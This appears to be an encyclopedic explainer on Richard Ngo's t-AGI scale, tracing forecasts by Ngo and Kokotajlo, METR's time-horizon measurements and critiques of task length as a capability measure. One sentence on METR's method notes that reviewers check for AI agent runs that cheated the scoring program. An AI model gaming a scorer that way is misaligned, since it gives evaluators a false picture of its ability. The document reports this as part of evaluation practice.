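# Richard Ngo's t-AGI framework: grading AI by the length of the tasks it masters

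## What a t-AGI is and why Ngo proposed the scale

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive tasks. Nobody has settled how many tasks, which people or by what margin, so two observers can agree about everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. The t-AGI framework replaces that yes-or-no question with a scale that grades an AI by how long human experts need for the tasks at which it outperforms them.

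Richard Ngo proposed the framework in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), a short post that condensed two Twitter threads. He was then working on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, which he had joined in 2021 after doing safety research at DeepMind. He resigned in November 2024 to work mostly independently, according to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*.

Ngo wrote in the post that he had formulated the idea two years earlier but had not shared it widely. He admitted that this invites suspicion, because readers would never have heard of the idea if he had changed his mind in the meantime. Daniel Filan's interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), from a year before the post, gives his account some outside support. Filan asked whether AGI is something a laboratory either has or lacks, and Ngo did not think it "particularly discrete".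 He expected systems that beat humans over five minutes, an hour or possibly a day to appear before systems that could do the work he considered strategically vital, such as long-term research or starting a company, which takes six months or a year.

Ngo also objects to defining AGI by a single threshold. The threshold does little harm while every existing system is far below it. As systems get closer, though, the term "AGI" has to cover both a system that can write a decent article and one that can run a research programme, and the years between those two may matter most.

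The scale uses time because task length is a rough stand-in for generality and is practical to measure with a clock. Ngo told Filan that generality can be thought of as coping with many environments, learning from few examples, or acting coherently over long periods, and that these are connected. In a narrow domain, a system can get by on memorised rules of thumb. On a long task, in a strange setting, or with little data, it has to infer more from less information.

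### The definition

A system is a t-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time t to perform the task.

Ngo doesn't list the cognitive tasks or give a percentage for "most". One reader of *Clarifying and predicting AGI* took "most" to mean 50% for both tasks and experts, which is the natural reading but more lenient than it sounds. With 1,000 tasks and 1,000 experts in each, a 1-hour AGI would have to beat 501 experts, each given an hour, on 501 of the tasks, and could lose to every expert on the other 499. A system could therefore qualify as a 1-hour AGI and still do poorly on many tasks that experts can do in an hour. A different choice of tasks could also change its grade.

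Ngo compares AI with experts because laypeople have little experience of most tasks. Most people cannot program at all, so outperforming "most humans" at coding would show very little about an AI's ability. He doubted that the exact threshold for counting as an expert would matter much.

The time limit applies only to the human. When a reader objected that timing only one side was cheating, Ngo replied that the framework is meant to compare what AI can do in any amount of time with what people can do in a bounded amount. A 1-hour AGI might need ten seconds for the job, or a week. This distinction is easy to miss. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, described its own "time horizon" (the task length at which an AI agent succeeds at a stated rate) as similar to t-AGI, and METR (2026) had to explain that the figure measures human labour, not how long an AI can work alone.

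The definition also doesn't say how much computing power a system may use, which a stricter version would, since a developer can run one copy of a model or a million, briefly or for weeks. Ngo suggested that the principled way to set a limit would be to ask what fraction of the world's computing power the task takes. He left this out because he expected that, in most cases, a system would either be unable to do the task at all or be able to do it with a negligible fraction of that power.

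### From one second to one year

Ngo illustrated the scale with six values of t.

| t | Tasks at which the system must beat most experts |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Answering trivia questions; recognising objects in images |
| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text; looking up facts |
| 1 hour | Sitting exams; diagnosing patients |
| 1 day | Negotiating a business deal; developing a new app |
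| 1 month | Founding a startup; writing a new operating system |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

In 2023 Ngo judged existing systems to be 1-second AGIs and close to 1-minute AGIs. He puts most tasks in white-collar jobs in the 1-hour row. Although these jobs last for years, their tasks are mostly short. The longer times add work whose parts have to fit together, where a decision on the first day limits what is possible on the twentieth.

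Ngo does not say whether a month means calendar time or working time, though a calendar month has more than four times as many hours as a working month. According to AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, METR later adopted the 1-month AGI as a milestone and counted the month as 167 working hours, since people cannot work around the clock.

The scale stops at a year because Ngo thinks longer projects almost always break down into subtasks that don't require the full context of the whole project. His example is the proof of Fermat's last theorem, which took far longer than a year. AI Futures Project makes a similar point about Facebook, which Mark Zuckerberg worked on for twenty years in stages, first programming the site, then raising money, then hiring. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) argues that if the average employee of an AI laboratory leaves within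 a year, then a chain of people who each work for less than a year can do valuable things.

One of Ngo's readers objected that learning a field is itself a task, and that becoming a surgeon or learning higher mathematics from scratch takes more than a year. An AI that could do every existing profession but could not learn a new one would still leave work for people. The objection has some force. A related difficulty is that somebody has to decide how to divide a large project, and in research that may be the hardest part. Ngo's "almost always" is probably right for companies and software, but less obviously so for mathematics.

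The same scale extends past human level. Ngo expects that, for any t, the first 100t-AGIs will be far better than any human at tasks that take only time t. For example, a 100-minute AGI beats most experts who are given 100 minutes per task. One of the 1-minute tasks is justifying an opinion. A person with one minute offers the first reasons that come to mind, while an expert with 100 minutes can read about the subject, discard weak arguments and rewrite. If the AGI's answer is better than the expert's, even the best human is unlikely to match it in one minute.

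Ngo states the claim as an expectation and does not make this argument for it. The argument proves nothing about tasks where extra time does not help people, such as recognising an object in a photograph. For those tasks, the claim rests on a guess that any system good enough for the long tasks will have passed human level on the short ones much earlier.

Ngo adds a second number to describe such systems. A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n humans who work together on a task for time t. Even when n is one, this is stricter than the basic definition, because the system must beat the best individual and not just most experts. Ngo typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, a system that outdoes all of humanity cooperating for a year. A reader correctly pointed out that nobody could organise the human side of that contest. The top of the scale is therefore an aid to reasoning,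 though a laboratory could test a claim about, say, ten people working for one day.

### Why longer tasks should be harder

The scale is useful only if AI masters short tasks before long ones. Ngo gave five reasons to expect this, each a line or two long.

Ngo began by observing that humans still struggle with coherence over time, the ability to keep pursuing one goal sensibly through a long task. He assumed that evolution had optimised them hard for this ability, so he concluded from their limited success that the problem must be difficult.

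A reader questioned the premise, asking whether people in the ancestral environment needed to stay coherent for more than a day. Another answered that they did, because they had to plan months ahead where to live, where to hunt and how to raise children. A further reply granted that evolution had selected for some kinds of coherence, such as lasting attachments and long-term memory, but held that reasoning abstractly through a complicated project is a different ability, which evolution has selected for over only about 50,000 years. On that view, humans fail at such projects because selection was brief, and their failures are little evidence of how hard the problem is for a machine. The doubt seems fair, but it removes only an analogy, and Ngo's other reasons concern the way neural networks learn.

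One of these is drift. Ngo argued that the longer an episode runs, the further it takes a language model from the fixed set of examples it learned from. Each step becomes part of the input to the next, so a small oddity early on produces a situation slightly unlike the training data. The model responds a little worse, which makes the next situation stranger still. AI Futures Project recommended watching Anthropic's model Claude play Pokémon to see what this kind of failure looks like. In early 2025, Claude spent hours wandering through levels that a person could finish in minutes, apparently forgetting where it was and repeating things it had already done.

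Then there is the cost of training, for which Ngo pointed to a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. For a neural network the estimate is a product of three terms:

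training computation = F × H × N

F is the number of arithmetic operations the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. N is the number of training examples, which grows with the size of the network. H is the effective horizon length, the average amount of data the model must process before the training process can measure whether a small change has made it better or worse. Epoch AI gives the example of a true-or-false question about a sentence, where H might be the length of the sentence. Balancing a pole on one's hand gives feedback in less than a second, while running a company gives it after months or years. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* puts this gap at up to eight orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100 million.

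Because H multiplies everything else, training with a horizon ten times as long costs ten times as much. Cotra estimated the cost of training a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. Assuming a horizon of one hour and a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, she arrived at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or $200 million. With a horizon of one second, the same calculation gives roughly $55,000. For transformative AI, her median estimate was about 10³¹ operations if horizons of seconds to minutes are enough, and about 10³⁸ if training needs horizons of around a year. She called H her biggest source of uncertainty.

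However, Cotra noted that a long task does not always need a long horizon. A game of Dota 2, a team battle game, takes about twenty minutes, but OpenAI's Dota system played strongly with a horizon of about two minutes because its fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy. Human overseers can also reward a promising step before the final result is known. Some skills may carry over from short tasks to long ones, just as a model that has properly learned the rules of arithmetic can add longer numbers than any it has practised on. Ngo's point about cost therefore holds only to the extent that long tasks require delayed feedback.

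Later evidence supports the mechanism better than the size of the effect. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* describes experiments in reinforcement learning (training by reward) in which the multiplier varied greatly between environments, as Cotra had assumed. But a look back at her forecast in Astral Codex Ten found that the choice of horizon hardly moved the final date. The large error was in algorithmic progress, which ran at about 200% a year rather than the roughly 30% she had assumed. Combined with changes in spending and chip prices, this meant that the effective computation available for training grew about 10.7-fold a year, rather than the 3.6-fold her forecast implied. Growth at the slower rate would take nearly two years to supply the extra computation for a tenfold longer horizon, compared with about one year at the faster rate.

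Long tasks also take more real time, so developers can gather less data from them. Cotra's scaling rule implies that the video-game learner would need something like 65 billion hour-long attempts, or about seven million years of play, whereas OpenAI's Dota system trained on 7,000 years. Running many copies at high speed helps if everything happens inside a computer. Cotra imagined a model spending a few subjective years on a theorem in a few hours of clock time. Extra copies and speed help much less with founding a company or leading a political campaign, which AI Futures Project gives as examples of things an AI in a data centre cannot practise a billion times a day. The data shortage should be worst for tasks whose speed depends on customers, voters or laboratory cultures.

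Finally, Ngo thought there were some reasons to expect the architectures of 2023 to be bad at long tasks. He did not say what they were, and he put little weight on them because he expected fixes as the field advanced.

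## How fast the length of mastered tasks grows

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo estimated that the systems of 2023 were a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs, but he gave no general rate of growth. In the comments, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, pressed him for one, asking when an AI agent would be able to string together a wide range of computer tasks over several days as coherently as a typical professional.

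Ngo called his answer "very haphazard". He counted 10,000 seconds in a day, took existing systems to be 1-second AGIs, and speculated that t would grow tenfold every 1.5 years. Four tenfold increases take six years, so he put coherence over several days six to seven years away. He added that careful case studies could probably convince him to double or halve the 1.5 years. An eight-hour working day has 28,800 seconds, but at Ngo's rate the difference adds only about eight months. The guess fits less well with his post, because going from one second to one hour takes about 3.6 tenfold increases, which would take more than five years at this rate rather than a couple.

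Kokotajlo expected t to grow slowly at first and then faster and faster. He wrote out his forecast and Ngo's year by year, with t in seconds, and filled in Ngo's column himself.

| Year | Kokotajlo's view | Ngo's view, as Kokotajlo understood it |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 seconds | 1 second |
| 2024 | 15 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 2025 | 100 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 2026 | 2,000 seconds (33 minutes) | 100 seconds |
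| 2027 | Infinite (singularity) | 500 seconds (8 minutes) |
| 2028 | – | 2,500 seconds (42 minutes) |
| 2029 | – | 10,000 seconds (2.8 hours) |
| 2030 | – | 50,000 seconds (14 hours) |
| 2031 | – | 250,000 seconds (69 hours) |
| 2032 | – | 1,000,000 seconds (278 hours) |

A million seconds is about seven working weeks. Kokotajlo stressed that each number covers pretty much all relevant intellectual tasks up to that length, so an AI that manages one unusual task of 2,000 seconds would not qualify.

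Kokotajlo expected the jump after 2026 for two reasons. First, he thought that once AIs were really good at all 2,000-second tasks, a bit more scaling and tuning would let them generalise to much longer ones. Second, he thought such AIs could do part of the work of AI research, which would bring 10,000-second tasks within a year and speed up research again. When a reader had trouble seeing how half-hour tasks could lead to a singularity, Kokotajlo replied that 2,000-second tasks included things nobody could yet imagine, as long as a smart, hardworking expert could do them in that time.

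Kokotajlo also disagreed about generalisation with Cotra, whose forecast multiplies training compute by the horizon length. He thought that Cotra, Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah expected transformative AI to need something like 10³⁶ operations of training, because developers would have to train it extensively on long tasks. His own figure was about 10²⁹, ten million times less, because he expected training mostly on short tasks, with a little fine-tuning on long ones, to be enough. If he is right, a tenfold increase in t need not require nearly ten times as much training compute.

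Kokotajlo conceded that the two forecasts hardly diverge until "it's pretty much too late". Ngo would measure the growth rate and project it forward for years. Kokotajlo would use the same measurements to estimate how much time was left before growth "goes critical". To make that estimate, he also wanted to watch whether AI research itself was speeding up.

### What METR measures

Neither of them had measurements of t. The closest measure came two years later, when METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon.

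METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, as they complete tasks as quickly as they can. The suite it used from January 2026 has 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts each (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average in which one very slow attempt counts for less. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid times and used an expert's estimate instead.

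An AI agent then attempts the same tasks, usually six times each, and a program scores every run as a success or a failure. Reviewers check for runs that cheated the scorer. METR ignores how long the agent took and fits a curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a human time t. A higher α means a more capable agent, and a higher β means its success rate falls faster as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when p is 50%, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). When p is 80%, the left side is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter.

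GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points determine the whole curve. Each doubling of task length divides GPT-5's odds of success by about 1.8, so its predicted success rate on a task of four and a half hours is roughly 36%. The 50% rate is an average over tasks on which GPT-5's success rates differ widely. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

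METR plots the horizons of the leading models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

A two-hour horizon doesn't make a system a 2-hour AGI, because the two measures differ in several ways:

- **Breadth.** Ngo's definition covers most cognitive tasks. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.
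- **The standard.** A t-AGI has to beat most experts. METR's agent only has to complete the task to the satisfaction of a scoring program, even if its work is worse than the human's.
- **The success rate.** METR's headline figure allows the agent to fail half the time. Ngo sets no rate, but an agent that fails so often would probably lose to experts who usually succeed.
- **The people.** METR times low-context humans, who have the skills but are new to the project, as a contractor would be. Someone who already knew the code might need much less than two hours for a "2-hour" task. Ngo doesn't specify how well his experts know the project.

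The 80% horizon looks closer to Ngo's idea than the 50% horizon does, but METR calculates both from the same fitted two-parameter curve. An agent that improves on very hard tasks can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon, as METR explained in January 2026.

Most of these differences make the time horizon longer than t, perhaps by a large factor. If that factor stays roughly constant, it does not affect the growth rate, because a measure that is always 100 times too high still doubles whenever t doubles. METR's data are therefore a better test of Ngo's 1.5-year figure than of the entries in Kokotajlo's table.

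### From minutes to a working week

METR first estimated that the time horizon of models released since 2019 doubled every seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR also noted a possible speed-up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, based on only six data points. By August 2025 the speed-up looked real but moderate. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days so far that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. He had thought an eight-hour horizon was possible by then, but GPT-5 fell well short of it.

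Gains were larger over the next few months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) described how this outpaced her forecast. In January she had expected a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she expected more than 100. She did not take the 12 hours literally, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR was running out of tasks that could distinguish between strong models. Its suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

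In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On the new suite, the doubling time for models since 2023 was about 4.3 months. In March, METR (2026) reported correcting a modelling mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

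*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave a further update in November 2026. The new tasks include more open-ended ones and some that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models still did worse on work that calls for judgment.

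Ten is about 2 to the power 3.32, so multiplying a doubling time by 3.32 gives the time per factor of ten.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Time per factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Ngo's guess, 2023 | 5.4 months | 18 months |
| Models since 2019, estimated in March 2025 | 7 months | 23 months |
| Progress during 2024 | 6.1 months | 20 months |
| Progress from January to August 2025 | 4.4 months | 15 months |
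| Models since 2023, estimated in January 2026 | 4.3 months | 14 months |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 12 months |

Ngo's guess of 18 months implied faster progress than the long-run trend METR later found, but slower progress than since the start of 2025. Every figure in the table falls within the 9 to 36 months he said he could accept, which is a good result for a guess made without data.

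Ngo's date looks worse, at least for software. AI reached tasks of a working week (40 hours), at 50% success, three and a half years after the exchange. Starting from one second, growth at Ngo's rate would have taken nearly eight years to get there. Most of the discrepancy comes from the starting point. METR gives GPT-4, the leading model when Ngo wrote, a horizon of about four minutes. Starting from four minutes, the same rate would have reached 40 hours in a little over four years.

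### How far the trend can be trusted

Measurements of how long people take on tasks are noisy, but METR's calculation treats each human time as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves changed much more. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

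An error that affects all tasks equally moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope, but an error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would cause an error of the second kind. The times recorded for those tasks would then be too short for a typical expert, and METR would be underestimating both the longest horizons and the rate of growth.

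Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, questioned the assumption in METR's formula that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced the formula's straight line with a flexible curve, fitted to the results and shared by all 26 AIs in the data. Their version predicted success on held-out tasks better than the baseline on all 12 of their measures. The curve is mostly close to straight, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks are about equally hard for AI whatever their length. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an AI than moving from 30-minute tasks to five-hour ones, though both are tenfold increases.

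The choice of curve matters most for models of the GPT-4 era, some of whose revised horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. It makes little difference for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted their estimates of each AI's underlying ability, rescaled to fit METR's chart, the points almost coincided with METR's horizons. METR's line seems to track how fast ability has grown well, even where its conversion into minutes is doubtful.

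The finding is a bigger problem for Ngo's scale. His rule that task length grows tenfold every 1.5 years makes most sense if each tenfold increase is about equally difficult, and at least one was not. Nobody knows the shape of the curve for tasks of several weeks. Cotra argues that it might flatten again because long projects are easier to divide, which is close to Ngo's own reason for ending his scale at a year. An hour of debugging is hard to split up because each step depends on the last, but a month-long software project already divides fairly well. AIs that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on projects of any size, with some managing the others.

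Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Insofar as it works, t could rise sharply without a matching jump in ability. Kokotajlo's forecast would then seem to come true, but for a reason he did not give.

### Steady growth or acceleration

On a logarithmic chart, Ngo's forecast is a straight line, while Kokotajlo's bends upwards and reaches infinity at a finite date. METR compared both kinds of curve in its original paper, and the straight line fitted much better for models up to March 2025. Doubling times have since shortened, as Kokotajlo expected. By late 2026 the horizon was growing about tenfold a year. The growth in Ngo's column is roughly fivefold a year, and in Kokotajlo's it is twentyfold from 2025 to 2026.

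The doubling time could also have shortened just once, with steady growth before and after the change. *METR Time Horizons* links the faster rate to reinforcement learning and predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once such training takes up a sizable share of compute spending. The November update shows no sign of a slowdown yet. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures of AI progress, but those measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The general t that Ngo and Kokotajlo were discussing may not have accelerated as much.

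METR's data cannot yet show which growth curve the length of mastered tasks follows. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (February 2026), Jonas Moss fitted four reasonable growth curves to the data. All four fitted about equally well, but their projections diverged widely.

Kokotajlo's later work made more specific predictions, and some have already failed. A reader of tdo pointed out that the accelerating curve in *AI 2027* put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. In August, GPT-5's was 25 minutes. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that the length of tasks OpenAI's models could complete with 80% success in the company's own work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's trend implied.

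Kokotajlo had proposed watching the speed of AI research, and this measure gives his view stronger support. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's AI capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts this several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. The evidence on the cause is weaker than the evidence for the speed-up. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive proof that AI was responsible, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

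Kokotajlo's forecast also requires the acceleration to compound, with faster research producing better AI, which speeds up research further. A one-off doubling of speed would only make Ngo's line steeper. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. At METR's latest rate, steady growth would take the horizon from about 40 hours to about 400, or ten working weeks, by November 2027, whereas t becomes infinite that year in Kokotajlo's table.

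## Whether task length is the right scale

Ngo and Kokotajlo disagreed about how fast t would grow, but both assumed that task length roughly predicts the order in which AI will master tasks. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, doubted this in the comments on *Clarifying and predicting AGI*.

### What people do with the time

Byrnes argued that what a person does during a month of work matters more than how long the work takes. He had once helped with the early design of an unusual lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. After a month or two of puzzling over how it would work, he had built a large set of interconnected concepts that applied only to that device. If someone then suggested a laser with lower peak power, he could immediately list the good and bad effects and start looking for ways around the new problems, even if nobody had raised the question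 before. Nothing on the internet closely resembled the device, so a language model could not have learned those concepts in training.

Summarising a 10,000-page book takes a person about a month, but several copies of a model can read different chapters at once. Byrnes expected AI to manage this soon, if it couldn't already, but he thought a month of original lidar research was "forever beyond LLMs" (large language models) without new algorithms.

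A language model keeps some knowledge in its weights, the numbers that training sets, and some in its context window, the text it can see while it works. The example rests on Byrnes's belief that a model can do things with knowledge in its weights that it cannot do with knowledge in its window. He pointed out that no context window would turn GPT-2 into GPT-3. On this view, a person who studies a strange machine for weeks ends up with something like new weights, while a model that works on it for weeks ends up with a long set of notes. Progress on other long tasks would then help little with tasks that require new concepts.

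Very short tasks can raise the same problem. The string theorist Ed Witten could use intuitions built up over many years to answer, in one second, many questions in his field that were far beyond the AI of 2023. The task's length includes that second but not the years of learning. Byrnes therefore suggested that the human in Ngo's comparison should start with only the knowledge that appears many times on the internet. He preferred to measure a task by how long it would take to train someone who had read the entire internet to do it, a scale adapted from Cal Newport's book *Deep Work*.

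Ngo replied that a month of novel lidar research is a one-month task, so under his framework it takes a 1-month AGI. He said it is unfair to test an AI on the specific questions that one expert has been studying, and that GPT-4 would probably know plenty about lidar in general that the expert didn't. He also objected to the training-time scale, because a college graduate needs no training to finish a long video game or spend a month planning an event, and the AI of 2023 could do neither.

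Byrnes then proposed letting Witten pose a question that no AI could answer, then answer it himself. Nobody would be cherry-picking on Witten's behalf, and choosing a promising area to explore is an important part of research. Ngo countered that an AI could pose a question that no human could answer in one second. That seems a weak reply, since the human would only need more time, whereas GPT-4 might never answer Witten's question. The definition can still hold, because a t-AGI has to beat most experts on most tasks, which doesn't require beating an exceptional expert like Witten.

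Ngo agreed that AI would not master all one-month tasks at once. He said he was implicitly predicting that it would master them closer together in time than one would expect without the framework. He also thought Byrnes had underestimated the difficulty of the book task. AI might soon write a passable summary, but it would be much longer before AI could beat a median expert who had spent a month on it, because the expert would explore the web of concepts in the book.

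Researchers could test this prediction by choosing tasks from different kinds of work that take humans equally long, then comparing the dates when AI first masters each. The dates should cluster if Ngo is right, but those for book summaries and lidar design could be decades apart if Byrnes is right. Ngo did not say how close the dates must be, so a gap of a few years would not settle the disagreement.

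### Long proofs, new professions and uneven skills

Ngo's one-year limit assumes that longer projects divide into parts, but in mathematics finding the parts can be most of the work. Fermat's last theorem went unproved for about 350 years before mathematicians in the 1980s showed that it would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, an apparently unrelated class of equations. Even then, Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove enough of the conjecture. Ngo could answer that finding the parts is itself a task, which a 1-year AGI should do as well as an expert given a year, but this answer fails if experts need a decade to find them. METR's tasks are far too short to show whether a year is enough.

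One reader objected that learning a profession takes more than a year. Ngo could reply that his scale includes learning, since it lists becoming proficient at a new game as a 1-day task and becoming proficient in a new field as a 1-month task. But someone who is proficient after a month is far less skilled than a trained surgeon. This may not matter for existing professions, because the definition ignores both the expert's years of study and the AI's training. It does matter for new professions, which the AI would have to learn on the job. Extending the scale to ten years would cover such cases, but timing humans on those tasks would take ten years.

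A system may also be a 1-second AGI at some tasks and a 1-day AGI at others, so a single t leaves out most of what one would want to know. *A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by scoring ten cognitive domains separately, including mathematics, working memory and visual processing. It takes the domains from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, compares the AI with a well-educated adult, and gives each domain a tenth of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, a weakness close to the one Byrnes described and one that would be a serious handicap in learning a profession.

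The ten scores show where a system is weak, but not whether it can complete a month-long project. The total, like t, can hide a major weakness, since a system could reach 90% with no long-term memory. A separate t for each kind of work would keep the advantages of both approaches but require much more testing.

Even that might miss some of the unevenness. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer, which is nearly Ngo's definition without the time limit. Mollick judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI because it was still well behind people on parts of many tasks. An AI that does nine tenths of a job superbly and the rest badly is hard to place on a scale of whole tasks.

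Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the broader complaint that no measure of AI capability has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius stands for the same change in temperature. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes suggests that task length has this problem too, though Ngo can still use t to rank systems.

### Why longer tasks fail more often

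Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, offered a simple explanation of why length matters at all. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

success rate on a task of length t = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

T₅₀ is the 50% time horizon, which acts as the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Setting the success rate to p and taking logarithms gives the horizon for any other rate:

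T_p = T₅₀ × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (−0.223 / −0.693). The 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would be 99% reliable on tasks of up to about 35 minutes.

GPT-5 does not fit Ord's curve very well. Its 50% horizon of 137 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but tdo reported 25 minutes, so the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.18 rather than 0.32. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, came closer at 0.25. This check is weaker than it looks because METR reads both horizons off a fitted curve of a different shape, which gives a ratio of about 0.2 at METR's average slope. Ord found that his curve fitted the earlier data roughly as well as METR's overall, with one free parameter instead of two.

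GPT-5's results on individual tasks are more informative. On most tasks near its horizon, it either always succeeded or always failed, whereas if length alone set the odds, it would succeed about half the time on each. Ord allows that some tasks may carry a higher risk of failure per minute than others, which would preserve his mechanism. But then predicting success requires knowing the kind of task as well as its length, which is most of what Byrnes wanted. Lidar design would have a high failure rate per minute, and following a long plot would have a low one.

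Ord's model is also in tension with one of Ngo's reasons for expecting long tasks to be hard, which is that an AI drifts further from its training data as it works. Such drift should raise the AI's failure rate per minute during the task, but Ord's model explains the data with a constant rate. Long tasks may be harder simply because they have more steps where an agent can make a mistake it doesn't recover from.

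People seem to recover from mistakes better than AI agents do. In METR's data, humans succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. If they failed at a constant rate over time, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. This could be the coherence over time that Ngo had in mind, although Ord notes that pooling results from stronger and weaker people would produce the same pattern.

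### Equal lengths in different kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, comes closest to testing Ngo's prediction. METR estimated time horizons from AI models' published scores on nine benchmarks. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web page were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate.

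A hundredfold gap is 6.6 doublings, or a little over two years at four months each, and METR itself put computer use about two years behind. If the rates hold, AI will master tasks of equal length in these domains about two years apart, which supports Ngo's use of a single t. Different growth rates would be a bigger problem for his framework. Tesla's self-driving system had a doubling time of about 20 months. At that pace, going from one-hour tasks to one-month tasks would take about 12 years, compared with two and a half at a doubling every four months.

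Video was an exception to this approach. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on clips shorter than two minutes and still answered 67% correctly on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR suspects that a longer video does not add steps to the reasoning, which supports Byrnes's remark about long plots. But a person can skip through a video and answer in much less than its running time, so the result isn't a clean counterexample to Ngo.

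None of these benchmarks involves weeks of building new concepts, and METR noted that they mostly leave out the key skills of management and nursing. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, came closer to the work Byrnes had in mind. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and to score philosophical arguments. METR's staff considered none of their evaluations useful, and the models scored the arguments less well than people did.

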